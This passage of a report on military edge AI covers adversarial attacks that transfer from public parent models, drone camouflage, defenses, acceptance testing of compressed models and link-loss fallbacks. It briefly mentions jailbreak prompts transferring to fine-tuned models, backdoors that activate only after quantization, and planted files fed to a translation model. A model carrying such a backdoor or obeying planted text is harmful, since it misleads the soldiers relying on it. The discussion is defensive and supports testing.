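| Another fine-tuned version of the parent | Nearly as strong as white-box | Much weaker |
| The public parent alone | Nearly as strong as white-box | Still nearly as strong as white-box |

Retraining all the weights changes how a model reaches its final decision, so an attack designed to change the decision of a stand-in for the target often fails on the target itself. An attack on the parent model instead disturbs the features it extracts from an image, and models fine-tuned from it still rely on many of those features. On average, knowing the parent's weights helped the attacker at least as much as knowing everything about the fine-tuning except the resulting weights.

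Retraining only the last layer of a military detector takes little compute, and van Woerden and colleagues found that it works well on clean images. But it adds almost no protection against attacks, according to Arakelyan and colleagues' results.

The results may overstate the danger to a real drone. Arakelyan and colleagues altered image files and tested models that label a whole picture, not detectors that also have to find the object. Attacks through stand-ins were less effective on specialized collections of pet and flower images, and military vehicles are also a specialized subject. Attacks on the parent beat attacks made without any knowledge of the model, but the team allowed the latter only ten tries per image.

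Other kinds of models show the same weakness. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) found that keeping a fine-tuned brain-signal model private does not necessarily protect it from attacks designed on the public model it was built from. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts designed to get around a public language model's rules transfer best to fine-tuned versions of that model.

Fine-tuning a model is weak protection against an enemy who knows which model it was built from. Hiding the original model's name adds little, because the enemy can try the most popular ones. Training a detector from scratch would remove this weakness. That may be affordable for a detector with a few million parameters, but it rarely is for a language model.

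### From altered files to painted vehicles

An enemy can't edit the image inside a drone in flight, so a misleading pattern has to work through the camera. Huckelberry and colleagues instead edited the digital images directly, changing each brightness value by at most about 3% of its range. They mention stickers and printed clothing as possible threats but did not test them. A shadow or a layer of dust on a truck would overwhelm a 3% change.

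Bolder patterns can survive. Researchers have fooled detectors in front of real cameras with printed patterns, but these tend to work only within a limited range of distances, angles and lighting. Simple geometry explains part of the limit. A camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view captures a pattern one meter wide as follows:

| Distance | Pixels across, seen head-on | Pixels across, seen 60 degrees from head-on |
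|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 33 | 17 |
| 200 m | 8 | 4 |
| 500 m | 3 | 2 |

At 500 meters, a pattern designed to make a detector mislabel a target loses any fine detail, and many detectors shrink the frame further before they process it. An attack drone eventually gets close enough to see the pattern clearly, but at 100 km/h it covers the last 50 meters in 1.8 seconds. If the pilot has already marked the target, the tracking software no longer needs the right label. These patterns are therefore a bigger threat to drones that choose their own targets.

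Mud and snow can cover part of a camouflage pattern, and a thermal camera may not detect it at all. White-box access probably helps an army most by letting it compare rough camouflage schemes before painting a fleet, rather than produce one perfect pattern.

Attacks through text avoid most of these obstacles. A language model receives a planted digital file exactly as the attacker wrote it, whatever the weather. Someone in the unit still has to give the file to the model, but an intelligence section that uses a model to translate captured files does this every day.

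### Defenses that can lock out their owner

| Defense | What it makes harder | Risk for a cut-off unit |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Copying files from a device that is switched off | Nobody present has the key |
| Keys that expire | Using a captured device for long | The model locks during a long outage |
| Tamper response | Studying or reusing the device | A knock or a repair wipes a working device |
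| Different models across units | Defeating the whole force with one pattern | Some units get a weaker model |
| Robust training | Misleading the model with small changes | Lower accuracy on ordinary input |
| Quick replacement | Exploiting a known weakness | Units without a link keep the old model longest |

Encryption would have kept Ukrainian experts from simply reading the files on the Russian drone's computer. But a device has to decrypt a model to run it, so an enemy who captures a running laptop may get both the model's answers and its weights. A drone has nobody on board to type a password. Its crew could load the key at launch into memory that loses its contents without power, but a brief power failure in flight would erase the key and leave the drone unable to decrypt its model. If only one soldier knows a laptop's password, the unit could lose access to the model when that soldier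 is wounded.

An expiring key limits how long a captured device works. If a laptop has to renew its key every 72 hours and the unit loses contact for five days, its soldiers have no model for the last two days. A seven-day limit avoids this but may give a captor up to a week with a working device. A nearby command vehicle could issue renewals over a local link, but that would make the vehicle a more valuable capture. Expiry also doesn't protect weights that the enemy has already copied.

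Both sides in Ukraine reportedly use tamper responses. DRONELIFE describes malware on Ukrainian drones that burns out USB ports, blocks new software on the drone's chips, or reveals the location of Russians who try to reuse the drone. The evidence for this is thin, since SAN's *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* traces such claims to a video that appears to come from Russian sources. Burning out a port also doesn't erase the storage chip behind it. Khomenko's *Russia Booby-Traps Starlink Terminals on Drones to Block Ukrainian Intel Access* reports that Russian forces have wired explosives to Starlink terminals on drones. This method would endanger any soldier who carried or tried to repair a device rigged this way.

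Automatic wiping is safer, but a false alarm leaves a device without its model. If 1% of an army's 20,000 devices wiped themselves by accident each month, 200 devices would need a new copy. Sending gpt-oss-20b over a 1 Mbit/s link takes more than 30 hours. A spare copy on an encrypted drive would help if the unit kept it away from the laptop.

Using different models across units reduces the shared risk only to the extent that an attack on one model fails against the others. If five of the ten drones in the earlier example ran a second model, and a pattern that defeated one model had a 50% chance of defeating the other, the chance that all ten missed would fall from one in five to one in ten. Using two models fine-tuned from the same public parent model would reduce the risk less. American forces are permitted to use few parent models, and each additional one needs its own tests and updates.

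In robust training, developers add adversarial examples to the training data with the correct labels. If finding each example takes ten extra passes through the model, training takes about 11 times as much computation. The model usually also loses some accuracy on ordinary images, and a small model has less spare capacity to absorb the loss. But this all happens before deployment, so the defense can't lock anyone out. It protects best against image changes like those used in training and may fail against new kinds.

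Replacing a detector soon after a capture is realistic wherever there is a link, because a 50 MB file takes about seven minutes to send at 1 Mbit/s. The replacement should come from a different parent model, since retraining the old detector may leave the same weakness.

For units without a data link, a force could store an encrypted second detector, unrelated to the first, on every drone. The decryption key can be as short as 32 bytes, so an operator could receive it as 64 characters over a poor voice radio and load it before launch. The second detector would take up another 50 MB and need its own testing, and the crew would have to know when to stop trusting the first.

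## Testing each compressed variant before acceptance

An army has to test the exact version of a model it will issue, on the device that will run it. Developers may fine-tune a downloaded model, store its weights in fewer bits, convert it for other software and run it on a different chip, and each step can change its answers. A good test score for the original model therefore does not show that the version on a soldier's laptop or drone works. The test also needs enough questions to detect any loss in performance that matters.

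### From the parent model to the device

Fine-tuning creates a new parent model, which rounding then changes. FitzGerald and colleagues made EdgeRunner 20B by converting gpt-oss-20b to 16-bit numbers, fine-tuning it, and rounding the expert layers back to 4.25 bits. OpenAI's published scores are for the original gpt-oss-20b. FitzGerald and colleagues reported results for the rounded version, as a buyer would want. But a unit that runs the same weights with different software on a different chip has another variant.

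Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how much several of these steps matter. They asked two models, of 9 and 27 billion parameters, the same 2,400 questions under different conditions and counted the answers that changed. Both models choose one answer from a fixed list.

| What changed | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
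| Nothing except a restart | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Inference software | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Number of requests processed together | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Routine used for one type of calculation | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Storage in 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Storage in 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

Storing models in 4 bits changed far more answers than anything else, but some smaller effects are easy to miss. One program chose its calculation routine based on which other packages were installed, without notifying the user. Two laptops with identical model files could therefore give a few different answers if one had an extra package installed. Restarts changed no answers with the inference program llama.cpp, but changed 20 and 22 answers when vLLM ran the 4-bit models. Testers should run the same variant twice, with a restart in between, to measure how many answers change with identical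 files.

Moving a model to a new chip can do much more damage. In *I-Parakeet*, Nishimura (2026) moved a speech recognition model from a phone's main processor to its AI chip. On the main processor, the model got 3.76% of words wrong. After conversion with the chip maker's standard tools, it got 100% wrong in both 16-bit and 8-bit form. Nishimura suspects that some intermediate values in the 16-bit version were too large for the number format. With a custom conversion, the model got 4.97% of words wrong and ran 7.5 times as fast as on the main processor. A buyer who saw only the result from the main processor would not have known that the standard conversion had failed.

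Other models perform about the same after moving from a server to a device. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026) compares small language models' scores on a server and on a phone. The largest difference on any task was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the size of the random variation in that test. The server and the phone ran the same inference software, which probably helped. The change in accuracy also depends on the model. *Hardware optimization on Android for inference of AI models* (2025) reports that 8-bit storage lowered the accuracy of a small image classifier by 2.94% and that of larger ones by 0.5% or less. Nobody can predict which of these results a new combination of model and chip will resemble.

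An attacker can also tamper with a model so that it behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after quantization. Researchers are studying defenses, for example in *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026).

### Answer flips

Two versions of a model can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many questions. Suppose a parent model and its compressed variant each answer 1,000 questions:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
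|---|---|---|
| Parent right | 750 | 50 |
| Parent wrong | 50 | 150 |

A compressed model and its parent can both score 80% on a 1,000-question test even if, on 100 of the questions, one is right and the other is wrong. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, called such changes flips. In their tests of six compression methods, accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points of the parent's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

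Gains and losses nearly cancel out because compression changes a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. The difference is needed because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option test corrects it only one time in three. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change more often because the model's top two options usually have closer probabilities, so a small rounding error can swap them. After 4-bit compression, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

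A compressed variant can nearly match its parent's accuracy score and still answer many questions differently. In a large test by Blagojevich and Sunderland, a 4-bit variant of the larger model answered only six fewer of 31,275 questions correctly than its parent. But it got 436 questions wrong that the parent had got right, and 430 right that the parent had got wrong. In total, 3.2% of answers changed, which implies that the variant also swapped one wrong answer for another on about 135 questions.

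For a soldier, a compressed model's new correct answers do not make up for its new errors. A mechanic who trained with the parent model may know that it is reliable on brakes and poor on electrical faults, but that experience becomes less useful when compression changes which answers are right. The new errors may also be concentrated in one critical task, such as calculating safe crane loads, so someone who knows the subject should read every answer that got worse.

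Dutta and colleagues also found that models with many flips did worse in conversation, even when their multiple-choice accuracy held up. Compression can also change a model without causing any flips. *Before the Flip* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about images stayed between 85.6% and 86.1% at 12 precision settings, while its internal answer scores shifted. The test should therefore also measure calibration.

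When a developer has no questions with known answers, total variation gives a good estimate of how often a variant's next token changes. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the parent model's and the variant's probabilities for each possible next token. If the parent gives three words 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the variant gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, total variation is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.1. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of them. The share of tokens on which a copy's most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation.

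Suppliers more often publish the KL divergence, which has the same formula as the distillation loss. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models, with each model measured on different text, as might happen when the figures come from different reports. In 11% of pairs, the model with the lower KL divergence had changed more tokens. Total variation ranked only 1% of pairs incorrectly. Neither metric measures how many complete answers are wrong, because one changed token may be harmless or may reverse an instruction.

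### What a tie leaves open

A tie with a larger model, like several of EdgeRunner 20B's with GPT-5, can simply mean that the test was too short. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and testers give each its own set of 180 questions, as many as EdgeRunner's infantry test has, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 180) = 0.062, or about 6 percentage points.

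Even if the two models got the same test score, one's true error rate could still be 6 percentage points higher than the other's.

Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Only the flips matter. If the variant loses L answers and gains G on a test of n questions, then

loss in accuracy = (L − G) ÷ n

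standard error ≈ √(L + G) ÷ n

If the compressed variant gets 55 of 1,000 questions wrong that the original model got right, and gets 45 right that the original got wrong, its accuracy falls by 1 percentage point. The standard error of that change is √100 ÷ 1,000, also 1 point. The 95% margin of error is about 2 points, compared with 3.5 if each model had answered a separate set of 1,000 questions. The true change could be anything from a loss of nearly 3 points to a gain of about 1, so a tester could truthfully report no significant difference.

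To show that a variant is good enough, testers have to decide beforehand how much loss they can tolerate. They accept the variant only if the data rule out a larger one:

measured loss + 1.645 × standard error < tolerable loss

The factor 1.645 gives one-sided 95% confidence, which is enough because the test only needs to check whether the variant is too much worse. With a tolerable loss of 2 points, the variant above fails because the upper bound on its loss is 1 + 1.645 × 1 ≈ 2.6 points. If it had lost 220 correct answers and gained 180 on 4,000 questions, the measured loss would still be 1 point, but the standard error would be only 0.5 points. The upper bound would then be about 1.8 points, and the variant would pass.

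This rule puts the burden of proof on the supplier. A short test makes a product more likely to fail, whereas the usual practice of looking for a significant difference makes a weak product more likely to pass a short test. A smaller tolerable loss requires many more questions. If a tenth of answers flip, a variant as good as its parent needs about 250 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a tolerable loss of 5 points, about 1,550 with 2 points and about 6,200 with 1 point.

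Cacioli used a two-sided version of this test to check that extra training had not changed how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli set the tolerable change in advance at 0.17 in either direction. In geography, the measured change was only 0.059, but its interval ran from −0.470 to 0.324, so Cacioli could not conclude whether the training had done harm.

### What zero failures show

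Some errors, such as a lethal drug dose, are too dangerous to tolerate at a rate of several per hundred. For these, testers often look for a long run without a failure. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of trials, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

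A limit of 1% may still be too high. If an army asks such questions 10,000 times a month, a variant that has passed could give up to 100 dangerous answers a month. Even a model that fails once in 200 trials on average, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A supplier who wants to pass reliably therefore needs a model that fails far less often than the limit allows.

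The trials must also resemble actual use and be independent, so 300 video frames of one truck do not count as 300 trials. Retesting until something passes makes it more likely that an unreliable variant will be accepted. If a supplier submits five variants that each fail 1% of the time, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will pass. Each new attempt needs new questions and a stricter limit.

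### US test policy and the 30-day goal

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In operational tests, typical users try a system in realistic conditions. Live fire tests examine how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing while developers are still building a system.

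The office that wrote the manual has since become much smaller. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 27 May, limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of good systems, and estimated that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office then had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. A letter from critics in Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), says authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30. The two initial civilian counts probably differ because some authorized positions were vacant.

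A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Remaining staff had more programs than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. They told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. According to the letter, the number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, and its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programs as of February 2026. An assistant on a soldier's laptop is much smaller than most weapon programs, so its testing will usually depend on the service that buys it.

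Pressure to deploy models quickly has grown. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set a goal in its January 2026 AI strategy of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It made this a primary criterion for buying models and said the department must be able to update them at every level of command. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law.

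The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, calls for rapid adoption of the most advanced models but also for rigorous testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review and 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In late July, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed an update. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, which a test in an air-conditioned office would not establish.

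The argument for speed is that waiting also carries risks. The Department of War says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that GPT-4 took 18 months to reach Microsoft's top-secret cloud, and much better models were available by then. A drone with last season's detector may miss newly painted trucks.

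Those who want fuller testing point out that laboratory scores may not predict results in the field, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned. A bad update is also riskier for a cut-off unit than for an office, because the unit may be unable to download a replacement. Because a drone that crashes during a trial has no pilot on board, CNAS also recommends that safety rules for test ranges reflect the different risks of uncrewed systems, which would make some tests quicker.

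Whether to release a new model quickly or test it first depends on what happens when the model is wrong. A new model for drafting routine messages can go out quickly if an officer reads every draft. A detector that chooses its own targets should wait for tests on the actual drone, even if the old detector is mediocre, because commanders know the old one's weaknesses. The 30-day goal makes the most sense for models in data centers. A model for edge hardware may first need fine-tuning, compression and conversion for several chips, and every variant needs its own test.

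NATO's policy is less specific about deadlines, but the principles of responsible use that the allies adopted in 2021 require AI to have well-defined uses and to be tested and assured for those uses throughout its life cycle. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. On a plain reading, NATO's wording would require a new test after a change of number format or chip. NATO gives no sample size or tolerable loss, so each country still has to choose them.

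### An acceptance plan

An army that wants to issue vehicle mechanics a language model on a laptop could test the model as follows. The limits are examples, and the army should set the final ones before seeing any results.

| Stage | What the testers do | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Save the hash of every file and the version of all software on the laptop | The issued laptops match exactly |
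| Ordinary use | Switch off the radios and ask 1,550 maintenance questions; give the 16-bit parent the same ones on a server | Loss under 2 points at 95% confidence, and at least 85% right |
| Critical questions | Ask 300 questions where a wrong answer could injure someone | No dangerous answers |
| Heat | Repeat both sets on battery power at 48 °C, after an hour of continuous work | The same limits, with 95% of answers inside three minutes |
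| Degraded input | Repeat both sets with typing errors, garbled radio transcripts, and missing or expired manuals | Loss under 2 points, at least 75% right or properly withheld, and no dangerous answers |
| Field trial | Have mechanics use the laptop for a week with no outside connection | Experts find no unacceptable pattern in the errors |

The minimum scores matter because the other limits only compare the variant with its parent. If the parent performs poorly on garbled transcripts, a variant could match it and still be useless. Testers should also check confidence figures and abstentions at every stage. Where a laptop lacks error-correcting memory, they could add fault injection.

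Mechanics who had no part in training the model should write the questions, preferably from real repair logs, and the supplier should not see the questions. Testers have to run all 300 critical questions under each condition. If they instead ran 100 in cool conditions, 100 in heat and 100 with degraded input, a perfect result would show only that the failure rate in heat is at most about 3%.

A variant as good as its parent would pass each of the three large comparisons about 80% of the time, and would pass all three less often. An army that doesn't want to reject good models needs to test with more questions or tolerate a larger loss.

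These tests fit within 30 days if the army prepares the questions beforehand. gpt-oss-20b takes an estimated 144 seconds per answer on a MacBook Air, so the 1,850 questions would take 74 hours. Three rounds would take 222 hours on one laptop, or about a day on ten, and somewhat longer once heat slows the laptops down. Using ten laptops would also show whether one behaves differently from the rest. Experts need more time than the machines because they have to read the critical answers and every flip that made an ordinary answer worse.

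A drone detector needs the same stages with different material. While the drone's own computer is hot, testers can feed it recorded video showing at least 300 separate vehicles in a realistic mix of military and civilian traffic. They can then add snow, motion blur, camouflage and missing frames. The drone should then fly, with its link jammed, against real vehicles on a range, because recorded video cannot show how vibration or a dirty lens affects the picture.

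When the supplier updates only the inference software or the chip driver, the army can skip the week in the field. It should still repeat the comparisons on the device, because the error rate of Nishimura's speech model rose from 3.76% to 100% without any retraining.

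## Designing the fallback when a link or a model fails

A model that has passed its acceptance tests will still fail sometimes, and a radio link will probably fail more often. Graceful degradation means a system loses functions in a planned order instead of all at once. A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state after a fault, as an elevator does when its brakes clamp during a power cut. A fail-operational system continues with fewer functions, like an airliner that flies on after losing an engine.

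### When stopping is dangerous

A tool that drafts routine messages can shut down when the link or model fails, because an officer can write the message by hand. But in casualty care, if software that controls the flow of a drug into a patient shuts down when the link breaks, the patient may go without a drug they still need. It may be safer to keep the last rate a medic set and sound an alarm.

Air defense allows even less time. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, normally works under direct human control. The operator can switch it to automatic mode when more threats approach than a person can track, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025). A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers the last 3 km in 10 seconds. If the gun stopped whenever it lost contact with a distant headquarters, an enemy could disable it by jamming the ship's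 radio. But a gun that keeps firing may hit a friendly aircraft, so someone on board needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on a radio link.

One device may need both responses. A medical laptop could stop interpreting scans when its model fails but continue to record treatment.

### Sending hard questions over the link

In a routing design, the local model answers easy questions and the software sends hard ones to a frontier model. The local model drafts an answer with a confidence score. If the score reaches the abstention threshold for that task, the soldier sees the answer. Otherwise, the software sends the question to the frontier model. If the link is down, the software stores the question and tells the soldier that it has no reliable answer yet.

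Suppose a local model would get 80 of 100 questions right, and the software routes the 30 with the lowest confidence to a frontier model that gets 27 of them right:

| Design | Right | Wrong | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model answers everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Routing with a working link | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Routing with no link | 63 | 7 | 30 |

Routing can't fix the seven wrong answers the local model gave confidently, because the software never sends those questions. In this example, 17 of the 30 answers it holds back were right. If waiting would do more harm than a doubtful answer, the soldier should be able to see the draft with a clear warning. The software also needs a setting for radio silence, since a question sent automatically can reveal the unit's position.

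An unstable link can make the device switch back and forth between models. If the link keeps working for 20 seconds and then failing for 10, software that reacts at once will switch 240 times an hour, and a request that needs 25 seconds of connection will never finish. The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning to the frontier model than for leaving it. For example, the device could switch to the local model after 5 seconds without a link and return only after 60 seconds of steady connection. With this link, it would switch once and stay on the local model. When the link does stabilize, the soldier waits an extra minute for the frontier model.

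### A simple controller behind a learned one

For machines that move, engineers can pair a learned controller with a simpler one that they trust, a design often called the Simplex architecture. A monitor watches for danger, and when it trips, the simple controller takes over. On a robotic supply truck, the learned controller might steer and choose the speed, while the simple one only brakes. The monitor has to trip before the truck needs all the remaining distance to stop:

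stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A truck moving at 10 meters per second (36 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², needs 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 meters to stop. A monitor that triggers braking when an obstacle is 20 meters away therefore leaves a margin of 2.5 meters. On ice, where the truck might brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 55 meters, and the same monitor triggers braking 35 meters too late. The trusted monitor, like the learned controller, can therefore fail in unfamiliar conditions. Both can also miss the same obstacle if they rely on one muddy camera, so the monitor should have its own sensor, such as radar.

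False alarms also matter, because a truck that stops in a convoy under fire endangers everyone behind it. A monitor that checks the road 10 times a second and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks would stop the truck about every 2.8 hours. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most isolated errors, but it would delay a necessary stop by 0.2 seconds, or 2 meters of travel at 10 meters per second.

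If the learned controller regains control as soon as the truck has stopped, it may drive at the same obstacle again. The software could wait to return control until the 30 meters ahead are clear. If the simple controller takes over twice in a minute, the software could leave it in control until a person resets it.

This design needs a simple action that is nearly always safe, such as braking. No simple program can take over writing an intelligence summary, so the closest equivalents for language models are a stored page, a checklist or a blank form.

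### Checking outputs before other software uses them

Programs that use a language model's output often need it in a fixed format. In *Less Is More*, Oliveira (2026) describes spending five days in April fitting small models into an Android word game that works offline. The two models in the final version had about 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. In the first design, a model had to produce a word, a category, a difficulty level and five hints in JSON, a common text format for data.

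Most early outputs wrapped the data in extra formatting, which broke the program. After Oliveira told the models to leave the formatting out, it still appeared in roughly 20 to 30% of outputs. The smaller model also translated field names, such as "hints" into the Portuguese "dicas". Between 30 and 50% of early words had the wrong number of letters, and stronger instructions lowered that only to 10 to 15%.

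Oliveira's software handled bad formatting in stages. It removed damaged characters and extra formatting, tried to read the data, and then searched the text for anything that looked like a data record. As a last resort, it ignored the field names and guessed each field from its contents, assuming, for example, that any list was the hints. About 15 to 20% of the smaller model's usable outputs needed this guess. A wrong guess does little harm in a word game, but the two numbers in a grid reference look alike, and swapping them can send people to the wrong place. A military program should reject any output whose fields it would have to guess.

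When a word broke a rule, the software told the model why and asked again, which worked better than repeating the request. A usable puzzle took 2.5 attempts on average. If attempts are independent, each succeeds 40% of the time, and three in a row fail 0.6³ = 22% of the time. Three attempts would take over seven minutes at the estimated 144 seconds per answer for gpt-oss-20b on a MacBook Air. The software therefore needs a limit on retries and something to show when it reaches that limit.

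Retries can also hide an error. Suppose a model calculates that a convoy needs 9,000 liters of fuel and a rule rejects anything above 5,000. If the software sends the limit to the model, the next answer may be 4,900, which passes the check but may have no better basis. When a calculated value fails, the software should show the failure to a person or recalculate the value with ordinary code. The rule may also be wrong, such as when the convoy has doubled in size since the rule was written, so a supply officer needs a way to override the rule and record why.

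Giving the model less to do helped most. Oliveira estimates that if each field has an 85% chance of being right, all seven fields will be right 32% of the time, but two fields will both be right 72% of the time. In the final version, the game takes each word from a prepared list, which eliminated words of the wrong length, and the model writes only three short hints. If the hints fail, the game shows stock ones, such as how many letters the word has. Similarly, a maintenance assistant could take the part number from a catalog, let the model explain how to fit the part, and show the manual page if the explanation fails.

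These are one developer's observations of one game, not a controlled experiment, and larger models may follow formats much better. Oliveira also suggests that the software running a model could allow only tokens that keep the format valid. That would prevent broken formatting but not errors in the content, such as a wrong torque setting.

### Rechecking when the link returns

A cut-off unit has to act on some answers that nobody outside has checked. The device can store each of these answers with the question, the time, the versions of the model and documents, and how the soldier used it. Once the link is steady, the software sends them to a frontier model or a specialist to check.

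After a long outage, there may be too many provisional outputs to check quickly. If a battalion has 400 and a specialist needs three minutes for each, checking them all takes 20 hours. The specialist should start with answers that can still change what someone does, such as a drug dose due again in an hour. When a check finds an error, the software should warn whoever used the answer and flag anything calculated from it, such as tomorrow's supply request if it used a wrong fuel estimate.

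A bug in Oliveira's game could, in a recheck queue, mark an unchecked dose as confirmed. The game's background job system kept the result of the previous job, so when a player started a new one, the screen immediately reported success. Each output therefore needs its own identification number, and the software should accept a confirmation only if it carries the same number. The numbers also prevent a broken connection from causing the same fuel order to go through twice. In another bug, the game restarted without its model in memory and the job kept retrying forever, which would drain the battery on a patrol.

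The recheck itself can be wrong. The frontier model may share the local model's mistake, or it may lack something the medic could see.

Records can also conflict after an outage. Killcommons, in *Edge-Enabled Multimodal Clinical Workflows Under DIL Operational Constraints*, describes a medical server that continues to process images and reports offline, then resolves conflicts "deterministically" when it reconnects. The same conflicting records therefore always produce the same result, but that result may be wrong. If the rule keeps the latest entry, a later form from an evacuation crew could overwrite a medic's note about an allergy. For such entries, keeping both versions and having a clinician choose would be safer.

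### A medical assistant losing its link

The following hypothetical design combines these pieces for a laptop at an aid station. The laptop's weak network link carries 64 kbit/s, enough to send a 2 KB text message in a quarter of a second or a 1 MB image in about two minutes.

| Task | Full link | Weak link | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record treatment | Saves and sends everything | Sends text; photos wait | Saves everything for later |
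| Find a page in the treatment manual | Works on the laptop | Works on the laptop | Works on the laptop |
| Check a dose against a stored limit | Fixed rule | Fixed rule | Fixed rule |
| Suggest whom to evacuate first | Frontier model suggests; surgeon confirms | Local model suggests; surgeon confirms by text | Medic uses a stored checklist |
| Interpret an ultrasound scan | Specialist watches live | Specialist gets one still image | Dropped |
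| Show blood stocks elsewhere | Live figure | Update every 10 minutes | Last figure with its time; hidden after an hour |
| Message to the medic | "Connected. Surgeon available." | "Weak link. Surgeon replies by text. Images take 2 minutes." | "No link since 14:10. No outside checks. Scan reading is off." |

If the link returns at 15:40 for only 20 seconds, the laptop stays in its offline mode. Once the link has been steady for a minute, the laptop sends its provisional outputs, starting with doses, and the message changes to "Link restored. Six answers still unchecked."

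Dropping the model's evacuation advice is the most debatable choice. A wrong suggestion could delay a dying casualty's evacuation, and the surgeon can't catch the mistake without a link. Killcommons' design keeps local decision support for sorting casualties at the first, disconnected level of care. Keeping the model would be better if medics made better decisions with it than with a checklist. Killcommons reports that workflows continued without interruption during trials but has not yet published measurements.

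Killcommons also wants the interface to hide the state of the network, so that clinicians work the same way regardless of the connection. Keeping the buttons in the same places would help a medic under stress. But if the answers look the same too, the medic can't tell whether a specialist has checked a reading. The label should therefore appear beside each answer, where a busy medic is more likely to see it than in a corner of the screen.

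The staff also need to know who takes over a dropped task. For the planned server clusters in the Pacific, Defense One quotes Hobgood as saying that commanders will assign some of a unit's ten or so tasks to people and the rest to AI agents. A unit would need a separate list of assignments for each state of the link, because an agent that depends on the cloud may be unable to do its task offline. It should also practice with the offline list before it needs it.

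### What a drone does when its link fails

A drone usually treats its link as lost when it has received no valid control message for a set time. It then follows a rule the crew chose before takeoff.

| Behavior | When it helps | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | The interruption is short | The battery runs down and the drone is easy to hit |
| Climb | A hill blocks the signal | The enemy sees the drone more easily |
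| Return to its launch point | The drone can still navigate | An enemy can follow it to the crew |
| Land immediately | The ground below is friendly | The enemy captures the drone |
| Continue a planned route | The task is to photograph a fixed area | The crew can't cancel or change the task |
| Continue to a marked target | The attack is seconds from finishing | The software may have switched to another object |

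Crews often combine several of these fallbacks, for example by having the drone circle for a while and then return. The battery limits how long it can circle. A drone that is 10 km away and flies at 60 km/h needs 10 minutes to get back, so with 25 minutes of power left it can circle for at most 15. A headwind of 20 km/h lengthens the return to 15 minutes and cuts the circling time to 10.

The time limit for declaring the link lost involves the same trade-off as routing. One Ukrainian corps reported Starlink interruptions of 10 to 20 seconds, so a drone that turns back after 5 seconds would abandon its mission each time. A 30-second limit would avoid this, but a drone flying at 100 km/h would travel 830 meters before reacting to a real loss.

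An enemy who knows a drone's fallback rule can exploit it. If every drone returns when it loses its link, the enemy can end an attack by jamming the link, without shooting anything down. If the enemy also jams GPS, the drones may not find their way back.

### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets rules for weapons but does not cover unarmed drones or software such as the medical assistant. It has no separate rule for lost communications, though it lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure.

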